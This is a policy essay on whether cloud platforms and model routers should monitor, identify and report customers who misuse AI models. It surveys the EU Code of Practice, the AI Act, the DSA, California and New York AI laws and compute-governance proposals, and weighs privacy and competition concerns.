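Developers can voluntarily join the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers should monitor models after release, for example through incident report forms, studies of public forums for patterns of use, and logging that protects privacy. They should also make it easier for downstream companies and users to report incidents to them. An agreement that AWS will tell Anthropic about serious misuse of Claude would fit these measures well, but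 the Code does not require one.

The Code gives the developer two days to make its first report to the authorities about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. If AWS takes three weeks to tell Anthropic that a Bedrock customer used Claude to disrupt a power grid, Anthropic may meet its deadline even though the authorities learn about the attack three weeks late.

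A platform that only offers another company's model does not take on a provider's duties under the AI Act. It can become a provider if it puts its own name on a model or changes one substantially, and Google and Amazon are providers of the models they develop. The Act's rules for distributors of AI systems mainly concern paperwork for high-risk systems and do not require anyone to monitor prompts.

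The EU's Digital Services Act may reach intermediaries more directly. It prohibits imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what they store or transmit. It also requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens life or safety. A hosting service is one that stores information at a user's request, so a platform that saves a customer's chat history might qualify, but a router that deletes each prompt after forwarding it fits the definition poorly.

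American state laws on advanced AI also place their duties on the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report. OpenRouter does not become a developer under either law by forwarding a request. Microsoft or Google might be covered for a model it trained, but that would not make it responsible for everything a customer does with Claude. An intermediary would also have to check whether Illinois's SB 315 places duties on companies that train models or on those that sell access to them.

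The most serious harms these laws define are also far larger than those of ordinary misuse. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A network that used three developers' models to defraud a few hundred people would do a great deal of harm without coming near either figure.

### Whether cloud companies should identify and police their customers

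In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some who train large AI models. The Biden administration based the reporting requirement on an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

Even a final rule might miss many routes to a model. The draft covered "infrastructure as a service", where the customer can run software it chooses on the cloud company's machines. That would include renting a server to run a model with published weights. It might not include sending prompts to Claude through Bedrock, where AWS and Anthropic chose the software, or using OpenRouter, which does not rent out machines. The rule would also have had providers identify the account holder, which is of little help when a thief sends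 the requests with a stolen key.

California's SB 1047 would similarly have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers that bought enough capacity to train the most powerful models. It would also have required operators to be able to shut down those customers' work. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies help governments regulate AI in four ways: securing the systems they run, keeping records about customers, verifying what customers are doing, and acting against those who break the rules. Training an advanced model takes so much computing power that most developers depend on a few large suppliers. A regulator can deal with those suppliers more easily than with every possible developer.

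Heim and colleagues argue that a cloud company can often tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing power it has used, without reading any data. The company already has much of the necessary information, such as how many chips the customer rented and for how long. It could give a regulator that information without handing over the model or the customer's text.

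This works much better for large training runs than for misuse of a finished model. Writing a threatening letter takes about as much computing power as writing a birthday greeting, so the record that reveals a huge training run would not distinguish them. To find the threat, a platform has to examine the text or a good substitute for it, which largely removes the privacy protection that makes the proposal attractive. The other roles carry over more easily, because a platform could keep reliable records of its business customers and act on a well-supported complaint from a developer without reading all its traffic.

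The privacy objection becomes stronger if the government makes monitoring compulsory. The US Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and courts can treat a private company as an agent of the government if the government directs its search. Section 2258A leaves companies free to decide whether to scan, which helps prosecutors argue that the searches were private. A law ordering AWS to scan every prompt for crime would be much easier to challenge, and courts might exclude evidence from the scans. In the EU, the state would have to justify such a law as necessary and proportionate.

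Another danger is that the monitoring's purpose will expand. A government might introduce it to catch people planning biological attacks and later use it against protest groups or undocumented migrants. Strict limits on what a platform may search for would help, but the next government could loosen them, and the equipment and practice of collecting the text would already be in place.

One objection to requiring platforms to check customers for misuse is that it could harm competition. The largest cloud companies also build models, so if the law required Google to examine customers of Claude and GPT, Google would learn about its rivals' business and could decide which of their customers to restrict. Compliance would cost Amazon a small fraction of its revenue, but it might force a small router to close or sell itself to a larger company. A duty based on company size could exempt small routers,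 but attackers would then know which ones to use.

A narrower duty would avoid some of these problems. The law could require intermediaries to keep an accurate contact for each business customer, preserve existing records after a serious warning, and answer a developer's complaint by a deadline. An independent body could hear appeals from suspended customers. None of this would require scanning everyone's prompts. But these measures would mostly help after somebody had noticed an attack, and would do little to reveal one that a careful customer had split across several models.
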